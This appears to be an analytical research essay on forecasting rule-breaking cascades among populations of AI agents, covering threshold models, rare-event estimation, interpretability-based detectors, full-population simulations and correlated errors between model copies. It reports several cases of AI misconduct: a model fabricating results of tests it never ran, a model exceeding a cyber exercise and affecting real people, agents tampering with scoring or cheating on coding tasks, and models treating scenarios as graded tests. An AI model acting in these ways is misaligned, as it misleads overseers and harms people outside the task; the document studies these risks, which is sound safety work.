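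A few very poor forecasts raise the first average. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of forecasts for harmful answers were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were that close.

An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is impressive for events that never occurred in the test, but it can be too imprecise to predict whether a cascade will happen. Suppose a single instigator is enough to set off a population of a million agents. If each agent has a one-in-a-million chance of being an instigator, the chance of a cascade is 63%. If the true figure is one in ten million, the chance is 10%, and if it is one in 100,000, a cascade is practically certain.

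The forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that a forecast can be far too low when this assumption fails. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test with a million prompts will probably include none, while a deployment with ten billion will include about a hundred. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts gives no information about the dangerous ones.

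They found such underestimates in practice. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast for a small model was too low by a factor of about 60.

An event that thousands of agents have joined is an unusual input. Testers can write a message describing one, but they have no real examples to copy.

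Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, use the test to forecast the deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. They allow only changes that lower a prompt's risk score, because the model could otherwise become predictable by becoming uniformly dangerous. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, so typical errors became about eight times smaller. On toxic prompts, the squared error fell by a median factor of only 3.3.

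*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the probabilities themselves easier to measure. It tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 random responses to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

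Sampling 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common and correct for the alteration. Each harmful answer counts as p/q, where p is its probability under the original model and q is its probability under the altered one. If half the altered model's answers are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the estimated rate is 0.5/5,000, or 0.01%. The method needs only 500 samples to estimate a rate this low, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

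This method could measure how often agents would act first in a cascade. It requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside testers of commercial systems often lack. It also estimates the rate for one exact prompt, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude. They therefore combined the estimates for many prompts to predict the risk from new ones, much as Jones and colleagues do. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests doing the same with another method of estimating rare probabilities.

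The forecaster also has to decide what counts as joining. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures under three definitions. The strictest covers only harmful answers, and the broadest also includes gibberish. In a cascade, an agent that quietly stops working and one that sabotages its operator might both count as participants, but other agents may respond to them very differently.

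### Can internal activity reveal the threshold?

If a model's behaviour in tests is unreliable, its internal activity might show what it would do outside them. Anthropic uses a tool that turns a model's internal activity at a given word into a plain-English description. In one audit scenario, Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the conversation as a graded exercise. In another case, an early version of the model reported the results of a test it had never run, and the descriptions suggested that it was aware of making them up.

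Anthropic gives no error rates for these descriptions. The cases came from transcripts selected because something looked wrong, so nobody can calculate from them how often the tool would miss a hidden aim or report one that wasn't there.

Even a reliable yes-or-no detector would not measure a threshold. It might correctly report that two systems are hiding a willingness to join, even if one would join after 5% of the others had and the other only after 60% had. The forecaster would know that both could take part in a cascade, but not whether enough others would join to trigger either one.

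To get a threshold, testers would have to apply the detector at many levels of participation and find the level at which half the runs show an intention to join. They would also have to correct for its errors. Suppose it detects a share s of the runs with a real intention to join, and gives false alarms in a share f of the others. If the true share is p, it flags a share

q = f + (s − f) × p,

so p = (q − f)/(s − f). With s = 90% and f = 5%, flagging 47.5% of runs means that the true share is 50%. If the detector really catches only 80%, the true share is 57%. With a response curve whose slope is 5, that moves the threshold by about 1.3 points.

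Instigators are harder to count. If 2% of agents would act first, this detector flags 6.7% of all agents. It would flag the same share if there were no instigators and the false-alarm rate were 6.7% instead of 5%. To count the instigators, the testers would have to know the false-alarm rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

To measure s and f, testers need runs in which they already know what the model would really do. They can train models to have a hidden aim and check whether the detector finds it, but the transfer problem then applies to the detector instead of the threshold, because a detector that works on those models may not work on one that developed such an aim by itself.

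A model's internal activity may be more useful for checking the test than for measuring the threshold. If it suggests that the model represents 40% of the scenarios as tests, testers know they need better scenarios, even if they cannot say what the model would have done in a real event.

### Running the whole population

A company might be able to predict a cascade among its AI agents without measuring their thresholds. It can copy the agents, connect them as they would be connected in use, and have a few break the rules, which a city cannot do with its residents. If 30 of 100 such simulations end in a cascade, the estimated chance of a cascade is 30%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The simulations already include the effects of the network, the noise in each agent's decisions and who joins first.

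The amount of computation need not be prohibitive. If each of 1,000 agents decides ten times, 100 simulations require a million decisions, about half the number of queries Baumann and Starnini used for each post.

Testers can also use simulations to measure the margin, by replacing a growing share of the agents with instigators until the cascade takes off. In a large population like Granovetter's, with thresholds that have a standard deviation of 12.0 points, replacing about 0.36% of agents would be enough. If a population stays stable when 10% are instigators, a forecaster can tolerate much larger errors in the measured thresholds.

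This is the strongest argument that cascades among AI systems could be more predictable than cascades among people. But it works only if, during the test, the agents see and believe what they would in the real event.

A large simulation is also harder to keep convincing than a test of one agent. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of recognising the simulation and telling the others. The chance that at least one does so is 63%, and the rest may then change their behaviour together. Anthropic warns that flaws in its simulated computer systems can reveal a test even to a single model. It starts some scenarios from records of real work to make them more realistic, but does so sparingly, partly because a record produced by one model looks unnatural to a newer one.

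More realism can also make the simulation dangerous. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests. A simulation of thousands of agents breaking their instructions would need stricter isolation, which would give the agents more signs that the event was not real.

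The simulation only has to copy the details of the event that affect whether agents join. Testers can check whether believing they are in a test changes what the agents do by running the same population twice and telling the agents in only one run that it is a test. If the cascade stops at about 4% in both runs and the margin is wide, the forecast probably does not depend on whether the agents recognise the test. The check fails if they recognise it in both runs, so testers would still need evidence of what the agents believed, perhaps from their internal activity.

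## Does a population of copies need more precision or less?

A company can copy its own agents and run them all together, but nobody can do this for agents that belong to thousands of different companies, so a forecaster would still have to measure their thresholds. The forecaster may have only a few thresholds to measure, because millions of agents can be copies of a handful of models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an investor's estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for models that businesses build into their own software.

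A population of copies therefore needs far fewer measurements than a human crowd. How accurate each measurement must be depends largely on whether the copies act independently, because an error in measuring one model's threshold assigns the wrong threshold to all its copies.

### A staircase with five steps

Suppose five models run all the agents in a large population, and every copy of a model has the same threshold. The curve F is then a staircase that rises at each model's threshold by that model's share of the agents.

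| Model | Share of agents | Threshold | Participation before it joins | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0% | 0% | None |
| B | 15% | 4% | 5% | 1 point |
| C | 20% | 18% | 20% | 2 points |
| D | 25% | 35% | 40% | 5 points |
| E | 35% | 60% | 65% | 5 points |

The copies of A act first, which takes participation to 5%. That is enough for B, and participation then rises to 20%, 40%, 65% and 100%.

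The tolerance is how much higher a model's threshold could be without stopping the cascade. The cascade stops at 5% if B's threshold is really 6%, and at 20% if C's is really 21%. In a crowd of a million people, a two-point error in one person's threshold would change F by at most one millionth, but here the same error in B's threshold makes the forecast wrong by 95% of the population.

Independent errors also make the prediction less reliable here than in a large crowd, where they widen the recorded distribution predictably. Only four thresholds are above zero, which is too few for the errors to have a predictable combined effect. The next table assumes that A is certain to start and that the other models' true thresholds differ from the recorded ones by independent, normally distributed errors.

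| Standard deviation of the errors | Chance that everyone joins, as forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 98% |
| 2 points | 57% |
| 5 points | 27% |

Tests spread over enough wordings can reach an accuracy of about half a point. That takes 1,000 runs per model, or 5,000 in total, compared with the 160,000 people needed for Granovetter's population with a standard deviation of 12.0 points. But if the tests are a poor guide to how the models behave in real events, errors of five points are plausible, and the forecast is then more likely to be wrong than right.

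### When large steps make forecasting easier

The five-model population is fragile because B's and C's thresholds are only just met. When many agents share a threshold, there can also be wide gaps between one threshold and the next, and these can stop a cascade. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* compares two groups of ten agents with the same average threshold, 4.5. In the first, the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, and everyone joins. In the second, five agents have threshold 0 and five have threshold 9, so the cascade stops at five.

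The evenly spaced group is a small version of Granovetter's crowd and is just as fragile. In the clustered group, the reluctant agents see five participants but need to see nine before they join. If the reluctant agents are all copies of one model, a tester could record their threshold as 6 instead of 9 and still predict the outcome correctly.

A model joins only if its threshold is no higher than the participation the other models would reach without it, so a small error in a threshold matters only near that decisive level. Suppose A is certain to start and the other four thresholds are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100%. The chance that a given threshold is within one point of its decisive level is at most 2%, so errors of up to one point could change the outcome in at most 8% of such populations. For errors of up to five points, the limit is 40%.

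### Who is running which model?

The tolerances also depend on the models' shares of the population, which change when users switch models.

| Change in the population | Tolerances for B, C, D and E | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 5, 5 | Everyone joins |
| 5% of agents switch from E to B | 1, 7, 10, 10 | Everyone joins |
| 1% switch from A to E | 0, 1, 4, 4 | Everyone joins, with nothing to spare |
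| 2% switch from A to E | −1, 0, 3, 3 | Stops at 3% |
| 3% switch from B to E | 1, −1, 2, 2 | Stops at 17% |

A company knows which models its own agents use, but data on the wider population are crude. In a survey reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), 33% of 162 businesses named OpenAI's platform as their main one for running agents, 24% named Google's and 11% named Anthropic's. If the businesses were a random sample, the standard error would be 3.7 percentage points for OpenAI's share and 2.5 for Anthropic's, both larger than the tolerances of B and C. The survey also counted businesses instead of agents, and platforms instead of models.

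Usage also changes quickly. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) describes traffic on a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. In the first week of December 2025, the most-used model handled 12% of the text. By late November 2026, weekly traffic was 46 times as large, and agents' share of it had grown from 19% to 79%. A forecast based on the 2025 shares would describe a very different population.

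Small groups are also subject to sampling error. If 100 agents are drawn at random from the five-model population, there is a 26% chance that fewer than four are copies of A, in which case B never joins. Among 10,000 agents, the chance that the share of A copies falls below B's 4% threshold is negligible.

### When each copy decides independently

So far, we have assumed that every copy of a model joins at exactly the same level. But because of behavioural noise, some copies may join while others don't. If these chance differences are independent, they turn each sharp step into a gradual rise.

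Suppose A's copies always act, and let p be the share of another model's copies that join at participation x. Then

F(x) = 0.05 + 0.15 × p(B) + 0.20 × p(C) + 0.25 × p(D) + 0.35 × p(E).

Each p follows a logistic curve centred on that model's threshold. In the next table, the curves have a slope of 5, and agents can also stop participating, as they can in Macy and Evtushenko's simulations. Each tolerance applies when the other thresholds are as recorded.

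| Model | Tolerance if all copies act alike | Tolerance with independent chance |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 point | 17 points |
| C | 2 points | 17 points |
| D | 5 points | 19 points |
| E | 5 points | 19 points |

If B's threshold is really 6%, a population whose copies act alike stops at 5% participation. If chance affects each copy independently, though, about 45% of B's copies join at that level, along with a few of C's. This raises participation to 13%, which is enough to keep the cascade going until nearly everyone has joined.

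Lasting differences between copies have a similar effect. Businesses give the same model different instructions, which could shift its threshold. If the thresholds of each model's copies have a standard deviation of two percentage points, the cascade again reaches nearly every copy when B's average threshold is 6%.

In the simplest case, the whole population consists of copies of one model. With a slope of 5, nearly all copies join if the model's threshold is below about 19.7%. Otherwise participation stays at about 5% or less. With a slope of 2.5, the critical threshold rises to about 31.9%, so testers have to measure the slope, which describes how gradually copies respond, as well as the threshold.

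This kind of chance appears in experiments with copies of one model. De Marzo and colleagues put 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B in a group and ran it 25 times from each of several starting points. When 30% of the copies began with the opinion the model tended to favour, some runs ended with near agreement on that opinion and others with near agreement on its opposite. When only 10% began with it, virtually every run ended on the opposite.

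### When copies move together

Copies can also share influences that make them bolder or more cautious, since they may have the same instructions, receive the same update or read the same news. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in a widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it. A shift in a threshold could spread in the same way.

Vaid's experiments on cheating at programming tasks show how much one sentence can do. Without any teammate's work to look at, only 4 of 68 agents cheated. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 did. (The first group had been told they were in a team and the second worked alone, but neither saw anyone else cheat.)

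Vaid also ran twelve networks of 256 agents. In each, one planted agent always cheated, another 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the remaining 191 were copies of one model that made their own choices. On one programming problem, 44% of the copies with a cheating neighbour cheated, so they did not all respond alike. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, cheating spread to 30% of the copies after three more rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the choice of problem affected all the copies.

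Whether variation is independent or shared matters a great deal for the five-model population. In the next table, A is still certain to act, and the other thresholds have a standard deviation of 9.1 points, which produces a slope of 5. The rows differ only in which models share the variation.

| Who shares the variation | Stops at 5% | Stops at 20% | Stops at 40% | Stops at 65% | Everyone joins |
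|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | – | – | Almost certain |
| All copies of the same model | 42% | 21% | 9% | 7% | 20% |
| All agents | 45% | – | – | – | 55% |

When each model's copies shift together but independently of other models, the cascade has four chances to fail. When all agents shift together, the result depends only on B, which has the smallest tolerance.

Even weak dependence matters in a large population. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of an average when the members of a group are correlated. If each of N copies joins with probability p, and the correlation between any two copies' decisions is ρ (rho), the standard deviation of the share that joins is

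√(p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N).

For a million copies that each act with probability p = 50%, the standard deviation of the share that acts is 0.05 percentage points if their decisions are independent. If the correlation ρ between any two copies' decisions is just 0.01, the standard deviation is 5 points, and adding more copies hardly reduces it.

A company can allow for some shared shifts, such as a change to its agents' instructions, by testing them first. News is harder to prepare for. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which AI agents traded an asset whose true value the researchers controlled. When the agents read mixed comments about the asset, every trade they made pushed the price towards its true value. When they all read comments claiming that their estimate of this value was 25–30% too high, only 42–68% of trades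 did so, depending on the model, and adding more AI traders made prices less accurate. The comments also told agents to use the lower value, so the agents may have been following an instruction rather than judging the evidence badly.

### How similar are models' mistakes?

Several studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on factual questions. The average error correlation was 0.68 between separate runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of different models. At a correlation of 0.68, ten copies provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters.

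These copies did not communicate, but they made the same mistakes because the same questions were hard for them. In a cascade, the message that agents read corresponds to the question. If testers know that message, they can measure how the copies respond to it, and the remaining variation may be mostly independent. Otherwise, their uncertainty about the message applies to every copy.

Begin and colleagues found two ways to make the copies less alike. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the error correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, with little loss of accuracy. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44. Training models to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly had the opposite effect, raising the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger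 one.

Different models also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a four-option question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Ross and colleagues likewise found that more capable models traded more alike. They found no clear effect of having the same developer, but they compared only 21 pairs of models.

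*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These are higher than the average Begin and colleagues found between copies of the same model, but that does not mean the three models are more alike than copies are. The first study correlated errors in numerical forecasts, the second correlated right and wrong answers to factual questions, and such correlations depend heavily on the questions.

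None of these figures is a threshold. Two models could make all the same mistakes about history, yet one might join a cascade at 4% participation and the other at 60%. Similarity in one kind of behaviour also only weakly predicts similarity in another. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models wrote answers to open-ended prompts. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, but the average partial correlation was −0.22.

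The studies may be more informative about errors in measured thresholds than about the thresholds themselves. If models resemble one another, a test that makes one look too willing to join may do the same to the others. Suppose this error has a standard deviation of five points and is identical for B, C, D and E. The forecast that everyone joins is then right 58% of the time, compared with 27% when the errors are independent. Shared errors help here because the forecast is right whenever B's true threshold is no more than one point above its measured threshold.

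### Cheating rates are not thresholds

Models differ in how readily they break rules. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes acts such as tampering with a scoring system. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds the result for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

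| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two OpenAI models are close, but the Google models differ greatly, so a forecaster can't treat all of one company's models as a single step in the staircase. If a business replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Neon, its agents could all at once become much less likely to cheat.

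These rates come from tests that do not vary how many other agents have cheated, so at best they give one point on the response curve. They can also rank models differently from a test with cheating teammates. In Vaid's experiments, GPT-4.1 cheated less often than GPT-5.6 Terra when no teammate had an accepted cheat, but more often when one did.

An average over scenarios also doesn't show whether copies act alike. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could mean that it cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. In the first case, about 8% of its copies would cheat in any given situation. In the second, no copy would cheat in most situations, but every copy would cheat in a few.
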